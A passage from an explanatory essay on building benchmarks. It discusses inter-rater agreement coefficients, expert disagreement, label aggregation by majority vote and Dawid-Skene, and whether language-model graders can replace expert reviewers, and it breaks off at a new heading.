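Landis and Koch's labels are even less meaningful for AC1. On their 1977 scale, the two people who never read the items would be in "almost perfect" agreement. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can locate events in videos, had a second annotator repeat its quality-control decisions, most of which were "acceptable". Agreement was 91% and AC1 was 0.879, which the paper describes as "substantial to near-perfect" on that scale. Vach and Gerke warn against applying the scale to AC1, as does *Some common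 statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, because kappa and AC1 values aren't comparable.

### How to read a published coefficient

The same reviewers can produce very different coefficients depending on how, and especially when, the project collected their labels. If the reviewers in the balanced set discuss their ten disagreements and resolve them all, agreement rises to 100% and kappa to 1, but only because they reached a joint decision. To measure reliability, researchers need the labels from before the discussion. Qian and colleagues used these labels, and found that the accountants' kappas ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 across four tasks and their percent agreement from 88.5% to 98.6%.

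Those percentages also depend on what counts as one judgment. In the task of identifying financial figures, the accountants agreed on 98.6% of individual numbers but had to discuss 22.1% of items, because each item contains many numbers. A user who wants to know how often two accountants would approve the same item needs the percentage for items.

The choice of items can raise or lower an agreement coefficient. Leaving out difficult items makes agreement easier, while sampling disputed items makes it harder. Filtering can also leave the categories unbalanced. For *ViDoRe V3* (2026), a benchmark on finding information in documents, a model removed pages that seemed irrelevant before people rated the rest. Alpha was 0.469 and AC2 was 0.760. The paper attributes the gap to the filtering and treats the AC2 as confirming substantial agreement. The filtering probably did lower alpha, but these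 figures don't show by how much. It would have helped to have reviewers rate a random sample of unfiltered pages too, because alpha should be higher on that sample if they could recognize relevant pages.

Some papers give a coefficient for only part of the data. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), a benchmark of whether models know their own limits, reports 89.8% agreement in an audit of 420 items. The main text gives kappa only for the four main experiments, where it is at least 0.957 and agreement is 98–100%. If those experiments supplied half the audited items, agreement on the rest would be only about 81%. Reporting the four experiments separately is reasonable because Wang's conclusions rely mostly on them, but their kappa does not apply to the whole benchmark.

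Reviewers who see the same suggested label may also agree more often than they would without it. Qian and colleagues' accountants worked separately, but both could see the accounting tag the company had chosen. Although the guideline told them to judge the evidence for themselves, their kappa measures how consistently they checked existing tags, not how consistently they would have chosen tags without help. A label suggested by a model can have the same effect. If both reviewers of the balanced set automatically accepted suggestions on 40% of the items and agreed as before on the rest, their agreement would rise from 90% to 94% and kappa from 0.80 to about 0.88.

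Kappa is uninformative when one reviewer approves every item. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social media comments to track harms from AI, reports a kappa of exactly 0 for some batches in which one annotator never varied. Kappa has to be 0 in these cases. For example, if one person approves all 100 items and the other approves 95, both *O* and *E* are 0.95. AC1 would be about 0.95, and the paper cites its high AC1 values as evidence of strong reliability. But kappa and AC1 would be the same whether the first annotator had checked every item carefully or had clicked "correct" each time without checking.

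Finally, reviewers can agree on a wrong answer. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation from Stanford AIMS Lab, points out that two judges may share a bias that their agreement can't reveal. If 20 of the items that both reviewers called valid in the balanced set had a flaw that neither noticed, every coefficient in this section would stay the same. Missing the same flaws can even raise agreement, because both reviewers then give those items the same label.

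### What a report of agreement should contain

The table of counts is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can calculate any agreement coefficient from it. Ahmed and colleagues published theirs, so readers can see that their physicians almost never rejected the same answer. When there are more than two reviewers, readers can calculate the coefficients from the individual labels.

Menzner and Leidner advise researchers to choose the main coefficient in advance, since otherwise they could pick whichever looks best. They also recommend reporting percent agreement, how common each label is, and at least one alternative coefficient. James adds confidence intervals, missing labels and a description of the reviewers. For benchmark review, a full report would cover:

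- what the reviewers judged, the labels they could use, and whether the figures count items or smaller parts
- how many reviewers labelled each item, and what they could see, including each other's labels, the existing key and any model suggestions
- how the builder chose the items, and how many labels are missing
- the counts before discussion, with percent agreement overall and for each label
- the main coefficient, any weights or ICC version, the confidence interval and how the builder calculated it
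- how the reviewers settled disagreements, and how many labels changed as a result

For the skewed set, such a report could be short: "Two reviewers labelled 100 randomly chosen items before discussion. Each could see the answer key but not the other's labels. They agreed on 90 items, calling all of them valid. Each called five items flawed, with none in common (overlap 0%, 95% confidence interval 0% to 31%). Kappa was −0.05 and AC1 was 0.89. These labels give no evidence that the reviewers can identify the same flawed items, so a third reviewer will check the ten disputed items, and all three will label a new batch that includes known flaws."

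## What disagreement between experts means

An agreement coefficient measures how often reviewers give different labels, but a benchmark builder also needs to know why they differ. Depending on the reason, the builder may need to correct the label, clarify the guideline, repair the item, or change the answer key to accept more than one answer.

### Four sources of disagreement

The simplest source of disagreement is an accidental error. A chemist might misread a minus sign, or click "flawed" when they meant to click "valid". The benchmark builder can show the chemist the item again and correct the label without changing anything else.

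Reviewers can disagree without making mistakes if the guideline is unclear. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of annotators labelling names in a text that begins "Berlin decided". One labels "Berlin" a location because it is a city, and another labels it an organization because here it means the government. The builder should add a rule for city names and have the annotators relabel the affected items.

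An underspecified item lacks a fact that reviewers need. Suppose a question asks for the right dose of a drug for a child but omits the child's weight. Two paediatricians who assume different weights will give different doses, and no guideline can determine which is right. Harvey and colleagues call this problem "impossibility" and recommend reworking the data or filtering it out, which here means adding the weight or removing the question.

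Experts can also differ in judgment even when they have read the item correctly, know the same facts and follow the same rule. Two doctors may agree that a patient's chest pain has a 1% chance of being a heart attack. One would send the patient to hospital, while the other thinks that sending every such patient would put too many healthy people through tests. The builder can record both labels, accept either answer or, if the benchmark needs a single answer, leave the item out.

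Conflicting labels look the same whether they come from a slip, an unclear rule, a missing fact or a real difference of judgment, so the benchmark builder has to ask reviewers for their reasons and rule out the causes one at a time. Reviewers can first relabel the item, which should remove most slips. The builder can then clarify the rule and supply any missing fact. If the reviewers still disagree, the cause is probably a real difference of judgment.

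Annotators may actually disagree much less often than their raw labels suggest. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic online comments, annotators reviewed their own disagreements. They had originally given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and marked pairs of answers that could both be true, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different but defensible readings of a comment.

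### The argument for one right label

Builders who settle every disagreement and publish one gold label per item are relying, usually without saying so, on an argument like this:

1. Every item has exactly one right label.
2. Therefore, if two reviewers give an item different labels, at least one of them is wrong.
3. Wrong labels are noise, with no information worth keeping.
4. A vote or an adjudicator can usually find the right label.
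5. Therefore, the builder should settle every disagreement and keep only the result.

The argument can fail even if every item has one right label. A wrong label can reveal that an item is confusing, and votes and adjudicators fail when most experts make the same mistake. But critics mainly dispute the premise that every item has one right label.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts that questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?" have a single right answer, but not that questions such as "Is this comment toxic?" do. Plank uses the term *human label variation* for differences between labels that are all plausible, which excludes accidental errors. The word "disagreement" would wrongly imply that only one of the labels can be right. Plank cites a study that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data.

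Aroyo and Welty argue that, outside mathematics, truth is relative and closely tied to consensus. In one of their example sentences, kidney patients who received gadolinium agents show signs of a certain disease. Some annotators labelled the relation between the drug and the disease "cause" and others "side effect", and most experts could not tell which was right for the sentence. Aroyo and Welty therefore count how many people chose each label and treat a wide spread as a sign that the sentence is vague. In their experiments, the spread became stable at about 15 people per sentence.

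This example shows that a sentence may have no single right label among the available options, but not that truth depends on consensus. Aroyo and Welty themselves note that a side effect is arguably a kind of cause, so the annotators may not have disagreed about the drug. A better set of labels might have removed the problem.

Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, make a more practical case. Many items have several correct answers, and even when there is only one, disagreement makes it hard to identify. They recommend scoring models against the full distribution of human labels, known as a *soft label*. Suppose that 7 of 10 people call a comment toxic and a model gives "toxic" a probability *p*. One common score is cross-entropy, where lower is better:

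−[0.7 ln *p* + 0.3 ln(1 − *p*)]

Suppose 70% of experts label an item "toxic" and 30% do not. Measured by cross-entropy, where lower is better, a model that gives "toxic" a probability of 70% scores 0.61, and a model that gives it 99% scores 1.39. Both would be correct under an ordinary answer key.

Other researchers prefer to keep a single label per item and test models only on items with high agreement. Basile and colleagues object that this discards information and hides what the task is like. The objection is convincing if a benchmark's builder claims to measure how well models recognize toxicity in general, but weaker if the builder claims to measure this only for clear cases.

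### A mathematics item and a medical-advice item

A prize is behind one of three doors. You choose a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, always opens a different door with no prize and lets you switch. If you switch, your chance of winning is 2/3, because your first choice is wrong two times in three, and switching then always wins. When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant published this answer in 1990, many readers, including some mathematicians, insisted that it was 1/2. Kucharski quotes her remark that "math answers aren't determined by votes" in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*

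If 7 of 10 reviewers answered 1/2 to the Monty Hall problem, the answer key should still be 2/3. The split should be recorded because it would show that the item is difficult, but a soft label based on it would reward models for repeating a common mistake. An adjudicator can confirm the answer by checking each of the three possible locations of the prize.

The adjudicator should first check that the reviewers were answering the same question. If the item omits the host's rule, a reviewer might assume that the host opened one of the other doors at random and happened to reveal no prize. In that case, the answer is 1/2. The item would then need to be corrected, and choosing either answer by vote would hide the fault.

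Suppose the medical item is a question from a healthy 60-year-old man who asks a chatbot whether to have a PSA test, a blood test that screens for prostate cancer. Screening can catch a dangerous cancer early, but it can also lead to treatment, with lasting side effects, for a cancer that would never have caused harm. Six of ten physicians approve of a reply that recommends the test and four do not. They all know the evidence but weigh the benefits and harms differently.

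An adjudicator could only add an eleventh opinion, so the 6–4 split describes expert judgment better than either label. The builder could keep the split or replace the criterion with one that physicians agree on, such as whether the reply explains both the benefits and the risks. Other parts of the reply can still have one right label. For example, a claim that a high PSA result proves the man has cancer is wrong however physicians vote. If some physicians would change their advice after learning that his father had prostate cancer, the question is underspecified and the builder should add his family history.

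In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how closely physicians' advice matches a physician-written standard. They had physicians answer 285 cases from a Chinese medical benchmark, and an independent group marked the answers against 30 criteria per case. On average, the answers met 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. Some of the gap must come from brevity, since physicians can leave out points they agree with. Still, competent physicians clearly would not all give an answer that meets every criterion on a long list.

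### Physician disagreement in HealthBench

HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, tests how well models respond in conversations about health. Physicians judged whether responses met particular criteria, and their labels also serve as a standard for HealthBench's model grader. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgments, made by 186 physicians. The judgments covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

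Borgohain and Mariathas used a statistical model that treats each label as the sum of an overall average, the physician's leniency, how easy the criterion is to meet, and a remainder. They then calculated how much of the variance in labels came from each part:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Unexplained | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

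The physicians were about equally strict overall. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points, so replacing the harshest and most lenient reviewers would do little to reduce it.

The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and differences between good and bad responses that physicians agree on, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the case. They interpret it as inconsistency in physicians' judgments. A rough calculation separates the two components. For yes-or-no labels, the variance within a case is half the chance that two physicians disagree, or about 0.22 / 2 = 0.11, which is 61% of the total variance. Differences in leniency account for 2.4 of those points, leaving about 58 points of unexplained disagreement. The other 23 or so of the 81.8 points reflect real differences between cases.

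Borgohain and Mariathas also tested whether uncertainty in the conversation made disagreement more likely. A separate group of physicians had tagged some of the conversations for uncertainty, which covered 8,526 cases:

| Tag | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
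| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

The odds of disagreement are the chance of disagreement divided by the chance of agreement. They were 0.28 / 0.72 = 0.39 when context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, and 0.132 / 0.868 = 0.15 when there was no uncertainty. The odds ratio is therefore about 2.55.

The tags explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Even so, if repairing the underspecified conversations lowered their disagreement rate to 13.2%, the overall rate in these cases would fall by almost a third, from 19.2% to 13.3%. This assumes that the missing information causes the extra disagreement, which is plausible but would need an experiment to confirm.

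For HealthBench's result on genuine medical uncertainty, the physicians were judging whether a response met a criterion. They may all agree that a response should admit that the evidence is unclear, and cases about hedging did have the lowest disagreement of the benchmark's seven groups, at 19%. They could still disagree about which treatment to recommend. The result's confidence interval also includes an increase of up to 25% in the odds of disagreement.

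The biggest limitation is the small number of physicians per case, which was exactly two in 94.1% of cases. A 1–1 split doesn't show which view is more common, and two physicians can agree even when a substantial minority of physicians would disagree with them. If one physician in five would reject a response, two physicians chosen at random would still agree about it 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

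No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't separate slips and changes of mind from stable differences in judgment. One person can be very inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline category, only 53% of the time.

### Majority vote

If builders do want one label, the usual method is a majority vote. Suppose that three reviewers choose between two labels, that each is right 85% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

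0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.614 + 0.325 = 93.9%

With five reviewers, this rises to 97.3%. Voting works well against slips because different people rarely make the same slip on the same item. When a guideline is unclear or an item is underspecified, voting only selects the most common interpretation.

*The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) derives conditions, based on reviewers' reliability and the mix of labels, under which no other rule recovers the right labels better than majority vote. These conditions can fail when one label is very rare. If only 5% of items are flawed and the same three reviewers split two to one for "flawed", the chance that the item is flawed is 23%. The odds before the vote were 19 to 1 that the item was good, and a one-vote margin isn't enough to overcome them. A builder might still discard the item if losing a good item matters less than keeping a bad one.

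### The Dawid-Skene model

A majority vote also gives a careless reviewer as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) introduced a method for estimating each person's error rates when the right answers are unknown. They developed it for patient records, and researchers now use it widely to combine labels.

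The calculation is easiest to follow when the error rates are already known. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, by Passonneau and Carpenter, gives an example with two categories, renamed "flawed" and "valid" here. In the example, 20% of the items are flawed.

| Reviewer | Calls a flawed item "flawed" | Calls a valid item "flawed" | Label for this item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | flawed |
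| 2 | 65% | 30% | flawed |
| 3 | 90% | 20% | valid |

For each possible truth, we multiply how common it is by the chance that each reviewer would give the label they gave:

- if the item is flawed: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
- if the item is valid: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability that the item is flawed is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, even though two of the three reviewers called it flawed. Those two often object to valid items, and the third rarely misses a flaw.

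In practice, the builder doesn't know the error rates, so the method estimates them in a loop:

1. Give every item a provisional label, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those labels as correct, and calculate how common each label is and how often each reviewer errs.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every item, as in the example above.
4. Return to step 2, counting an item that is 70% likely to be flawed as 0.7 of a flawed item and 0.3 of a valid one. Stop when the numbers no longer change.

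Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carl label 1,000 items, half of them flawed. Ana is right 95% of the time, and Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time, but the builder doesn't know this. The expected results are:

| Who agrees with Ana | Items | Ana is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben and Carl | 350 | 342 | 342 |
| One of them | 480 | 456 | 456 |
| Neither | 170 | 152 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 816 |

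A majority vote is right on 81.6% of items, so the builder would do better to ignore Ben and Carl completely.

The loop starts from the majority labels, which match Ana's on 83% of items and Ben's and Carl's on 76% each. From those rates, it estimates a 33% chance that Ana is right when she disagrees with both of the others. This estimate rises to 43%, 47%, 50% and 52% over the next few rounds and eventually settles at 89%, the correct figure (152 of 170). The final labels follow Ana and are right 95% of the time.

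Ben and Carl each agree with Ana on 59% of items but with each other on only 52%. If the three reviewers make mistakes independently, the best explanation is that Ana is usually right, so the method can identify her as the best reviewer.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared majority vote with Dawid-Skene in a simulation with three labels per item, where annotators missed one category more often than the other. Majority vote recovered 79.4% of the right labels and Dawid-Skene 88.1%. However, two of the twelve simulated annotators were adversarial, with accuracy below chance. In a version without them, where errors did not depend on the category, Dawid-Skene's advantage shrank to 3.0–3.5 percentage points, which is closer to what a benchmark builder should expect from screened experts. Dawid-Skene also needs enough overlapping labels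 to estimate each person's error rates, which a small expert panel may not provide.

### When reviewers share mistakes

Majority vote and Dawid-Skene both work better when reviewers make mistakes independently, and both can fail badly when they don't. Suppose Ben and Carl had the same teacher and always give the same label, which is right 85% of the time. Ana works independently and is also right 85% of the time. The majority always follows Ben and Carl, so its accuracy is 85%, instead of the 93.9% expected if all three made mistakes independently.

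Dawid-Skene does no better, and it also overstates the certainty of its labels. Ben and Carl never disagree, while Ana agrees with them on 74.5% of items. The model fits these data best if Ben and Carl are always right and Ana is right 74.5% of the time, so it assigns a probability of 100% to labels of which 15% are wrong. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives a similar example with three annotators, two of which share training data and prompts. In that example, a method that assumes independence assigns high probability to the wrong label, even when it starts with the correct error rates for each annotator.

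Hard items can cause the same problem even when reviewers share no training. If each reviewer is right 97.5% of the time on the easy 80% of items but only 35% of the time on the rest, each is right 85% of the time overall. A majority of three is then right on 99.8% of the easy items and 28% of the hard ones, or 85.5% overall, which is barely better than one reviewer. Passonneau and Carpenter report a real example from a project on finding names in text, in which annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names.

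Expertise can lead experts to make the same mistake. Aroyo and Welty had medical experts and crowd workers label what sentences said about pairs of medical terms. One sentence said only that a physician was the first to identify the relationship between haemophilia and haemophilic arthropathy, a joint disease. The experts labelled it as stating that haemophilia causes the joint disease, which they knew to be true. The crowd workers read the sentence more literally and did not label it that way.

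Adding more experts with the same knowledge would only have strengthened the wrong majority. To catch such errors, a builder needs evidence that doesn't come from the same kind of reviewer, such as a mathematical proof or an experiment.

### More items or more reviewers

A benchmark builder who can afford 1,000 labels could collect one label for each of 1,000 items or ten labels for each of 100. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, studies this choice. Its two Google researchers summarized the results in *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026).

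They built a simulator based on real datasets in which several people had labelled each item. It generates human labels for *N* items with *K* raters each, along with responses from two models, one slightly worse than the other. It then checks whether the benchmark detects the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They varied the total number of labels, *N* × *K*, from 100 to 50,000.

The best number of raters per item depended mainly on the metric used to score the models. Accuracy is the share of items on which a model matches the most common human label. *Total variation* measures the distance between the human and model label distributions. For example, if 60% of people call a comment toxic and the model gives "toxic" a probability of 90%, the distance is 0.30. The table gives the smallest budget at which the difference was detected and the best number of raters per item at that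 budget.

| Dataset | Accuracy: labels | Raters per item | Total variation: labels | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive language across cultures | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

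For accuracy, labelling more items was usually better than adding raters per item. In one simulation with 2,500 labels for toxic comments, the better model came out ahead 86% of the time with one rater per item, 70% with five and 65% with ten. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) similarly found that one rating each on a set of documents gave more stable results than two ratings each on half as many.

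Korn and Welty conclude that the common practice of using one to five raters per item is often insufficient. They say that capturing the range of human opinion often takes more than ten raters per item, and that about 1,000 labels in total can be enough.

These budgets are enough for a simulator to detect a difference between two models, but they cover too few items for a real benchmark to represent a subject. A budget of 1,000 labels with 120 raters per item covers only about eight comments, and 250 labels with 240 raters per item covers a single tweet. The required budget also depends on how the simulator samples raters. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), changing the sampling method raised it from 500 to 2,500 labels for several measures. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their recommendations by collecting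 new data.

The simulations also count only labels, whereas an expert benchmark has to pay for writing the items. Suppose that each item has two options, and that reviewers are right 85% of the time and make independent mistakes. With one reviewer, 15% of the keys are wrong, which multiplies the gap between two models by 1 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.70. With three reviewers and a majority vote, 6.1% are wrong and the factor is 0.88. The precision of the comparison grows with the square root of the number of items, so we can compare designs by multiplying the factor by that square root:

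| Cost of writing an item | One reviewer per item | Three reviewers per item |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (budget of 300 reviews) | 300 items: 0.70 × √300 = 12.1 | 100 items: 0.88 × √100 = 8.8 |
| Ten reviews (budget of 1,430 reviews) | 130 items: 0.70 × √130 = 8.0 | 110 items: 0.88 × √110 = 9.2 |

One reviewer per item is better if items are free, but three are better if writing an item costs as much as ten reviews, because the extra reviews then use little of the budget for new items. The two options are equally good when writing an item costs about as much as two and a half reviews.

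Even when items are cheap, one reviewer per item is suitable only for comparing models. If 15% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect model would score 85%, compared with 94% if a majority of three reviewers decided each key. A builder who wants the scores themselves to be meaningful therefore needs several reviewers per item or another way to find the wrong keys.

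## Labelling by language models without experts

Getting several expert reviews of each item takes a lot of experts' time, so many benchmark builders use a *model labeller*, a language model that assigns labels or grades in place of a person. Some use it to assist experts, and others use it without any experts. Those who use no experts need to know how often the model is wrong and whether collecting more labels from models would correct its mistakes.

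### From guideline to label

A fully automated pipeline usually has four steps:

1. The builder turns the annotation guideline into a prompt with the rules, the available labels and the required form of the reply.
2. The model reads the prompt together with one item and returns a label, often with a short reason.
3. The builder collects more labels for the same item, by running the same model again or by using other models, and combines them, for example by majority vote.
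4. A filter keeps the labels that seem certain and discards the rest.

For example, the builder could paste the second draft of our ambiguity guideline into a prompt, add the question "What is log 100?" and run the model eight times. If all eight runs return "ambiguous", the question gets that label. If they split five to three, the filter discards the question.

The filter needs a measure of confidence. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) compares several, including the share of runs that give the same answer, the confidence level the model outputs when prompted for one, and the probability it assigns to the words it generates.

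Labelling pipelines often split the work into small judgments. In the Chinese medical benchmark ClinConsensus, Zheng and colleagues give GPT-5.1 the patient's case, a response and just one of the 30 criteria. The model returns true or false with a brief reason, and a reply the program can't read counts as "not met". *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of medical grading, has Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna judge separately whether a given type of error could apply to an answer, and accepts the type only if both models answer yes.

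Enthusiasm for labelling by language models without experts goes back to 2023, when Gilardi and colleagues reported that ChatGPT labelled text better than crowd workers. The result is now mostly of historical interest, because the models have changed and crowd workers are a low standard for questions that need expert knowledge. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compared six models from 2024 with human labellers on ten datasets and found that success varied even within a task. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models tested could replace a human labeller on questions about colour, but they did poorly on questions about shape.

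### The replacement argument

The usual case for replacing experts rests on agreement:

1. Builders accept an expert as a reviewer, although two experts agree on only some of the items.
2. A model agrees with experts about as often as they agree with each other.
3. Therefore, the model is about as good a reviewer as an expert and can stand in for one.

This argument is attractive because nobody has to know the right labels to use it. Two OpenAI benchmarks supply much of the evidence.

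In GDPval, professionals compare pieces of work without being told who produced them, which takes over an hour per comparison. Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automatic grader on GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. A grader's score is 1 for preferring the AI's work, 0 for preferring the human professional's and 0.5 for a tie. If two graders give the scores *H* and *A*, then:

agreement = 1 − |*H* − *A*|

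On average, the automatic grader's agreement with experts was 65.7%, and the experts' agreement with each other was 70.8%.

A gap of five points is larger than it looks because the scale effectively starts at about 50%, which a grader could reach by calling every comparison a tie. Agreement also understates differences in accuracy. If every comparison has a right answer, there are no ties, and graders make mistakes independently, then experts who agree with each other 70.8% of the time are each right about 82% of the time, while a grader that agrees with them 65.7% of the time is right about 74% of the time. Under these assumptions, the gap in agreement equals the gap in accuracy multiplied by 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the experts' accuracy, so a model can more easily seem to match experts who are less accurate.

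The GDPval figures also leave out 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader could not mark them reliably. Some required internet access, for example, and others involved running software in languages other than Python. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and do not consider the grader a full substitute.

### Macro-F1 and the HealthBench grader

HealthBench's standard grader, GPT-4.1, decides whether a response meets each criterion. Researchers measure its agreement with physicians by *macro-F1*. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) defines this as the average of the F1 scores for the labels "met" and "not met", which gives the two labels equal weight even if one is much more common. A label's F1 score is the same as agreement on that label, 2*F* / (2*F* + *D*), where *F* is the number of cases where both the grader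 and the physician give the label and *D* is the number where they disagree.

Suppose a physician labels 80 of 100 criteria "met" and 20 "not met". A grader that always answers "met" agrees on 80%. Its F1 is 0.89 for "met" but 0 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is 0.44. Another grader matches 70 of the "met" labels and 10 of the "not met" labels. It also agrees on 80%, but its F1 scores are 0.875 and 0.50, so its macro-F1 is 0.69.

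HealthBench reported a macro-F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna et al., 2026) repeated the test on a random sample of 3,000 graded responses. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj et al., 2026) tested Gemma-4-31B, a newer open-weight model, on HealthBench data. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo et al., 2026), which adapted part of HealthBench for Japan, tested graders on HealthBench cases that overlap with its own.

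| Study | Model against physicians | Physicians against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Agnoli and colleagues (GPT-4.1) | 0.707 | 0.681 |
| Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues (Gemma-4-31B) | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| Hisada and colleagues (range for graders) | 0.667–0.674 | 0.728 |

The model did slightly better than physicians in the first two comparisons and clearly worse in the third. The choice of cases probably explains much of the difference. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, macro-F1 between physicians ranges from 0.57 to 0.73 across HealthBench's themes, so a model can look better or worse than a physician depending on which themes make up most of the sample.

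Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that GPT-4.1's score reflects a ceiling set by the physicians' disagreements. Such a ceiling must exist, but it is higher than the rate at which physicians agree with each other. If each case has a correct label and physicians err independently at equal rates, their 22.5% disagreement rate means that each is right about 87% of the time. A perfect grader would therefore match about 87% of their individual labels, so a model that matches only 77.5%, the rate at which two physicians agree, still has plenty of room to improve.

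A model's agreement with experts is also weak evidence that its labels are right if the experts hardly agree with each other. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had Gemma-4-31B choose the safer of two medical answers. Its kappa with clinicians was 0.311, and the clinicians' kappa with each other was 0.306. By the replacement argument, the model can replace a clinician here, but a benchmark builder should not rely on labels from either.

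### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues turned the replacement argument into a statistical procedure, the *alternative annotator test*. It needs at least three people who label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them, and works as follows:

1. Set one annotator aside, say Ana.
2. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same label as the model, and the share who chose the same label as Ana.
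3. Give the model a point if its share is at least as high as Ana's, and give Ana a point if hers is at least as high as the model's. If they tie, both get a point.
4. Divide each total by the number of items. The results are the two *advantage probabilities*.
5. Subtract an allowance, *ε*, from Ana's probability, because the model is cheaper and easier to use. Use a paired *t*-test to check whether the model's probability is significantly higher than what remains.
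6. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests.
7. Accept the model if it passes against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose that, out of 100 items, Ana is closer to the others on 15, the model is closer on 10, and they tie on 75. Ties count for both, so the model's probability is 0.85 and Ana's is 0.90. Calderon and colleagues recommend an *ε* of 0.20 for experts, which lowers Ana's figure to 0.70. The difference in the test is 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15 and its standard error is about 0.05, so *t* is −3. The model passes easily even though Ana did better, but it would fail if *ε* were zero.

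The result therefore depends heavily on the size of the allowance, *ε*. In the main experiments, which gave the models no worked examples, every model failed on nearly every dataset when *ε* was below 0.05, and nearly every model passed when it was above 0.30. The recommended allowance is 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.10 for crowd workers, so the test is more lenient when the annotators are more expert. This makes sense for a researcher weighing cost against quality, but less sense for an answer key, because a wrong key does the same damage however much the expert would have cost.

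With the recommended allowances, at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets under some form of prompting. The exception was a set of expert comparisons between chatbot conversations. All six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old, so their failures are little evidence of how current models would perform.

Calderon and colleagues prove that a model gets the highest possible score on the test by always predicting the annotators' majority label. If the experts share a mistake, a model that corrects it scores lower than one that repeats it, and better models won't remove this limitation.

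*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* compares its automatic grader with three chief physicians, using their majority label as the standard. One way to pass is for the 95% confidence interval around the grader's macro-F1 to include the physicians' average. A smaller sample widens the interval, which makes it easier for the grader to pass. The comparison also favours the physicians, because each one's vote counts towards the majority label.

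### One expert or a whole panel

Even conclusive evidence that a model agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other would not justify replacing all the experts. Suppose that two experts are each right on 85% of yes-or-no items and make independent mistakes. They are both right or both wrong, and therefore agree, on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of items. A model that is right 83% of the time, also with independent mistakes, agrees with an expert on 0.85 × 0.83 + 0.15 × 0.17 = 73.1%. Judged by these agreement rates, the model is almost as good as an expert, and this is true for a single label.

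When a benchmark builder combines labels by majority vote, experts who err independently can outvote each other's errors, but identical copies of a model repeat the same mistakes.

| Panel | Right labels |
|---|---|
| One expert | 85% |
| One copy of the model | 83% |
| Three experts | 93.9% |
| Two experts and one copy of the model | 93.4% |
| One expert and two copies of the model | 83% |
| Three copies of the model | 83% |

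Replacing one of the three experts with a model causes a loss of half a percentage point. Replacing a second with a copy of the same model causes a loss of more than ten, because the two copies always outvote the remaining expert. The replacement argument supports giving a model one place on a panel of experts, but not a fully automated pipeline with no experts.

Repeated runs of a model can produce different labels because most models have some randomness in their output, and a benchmark builder can also combine labels from different companies' models. Combining labels helps less when the runs or models often make the same mistakes.

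### Correlated errors

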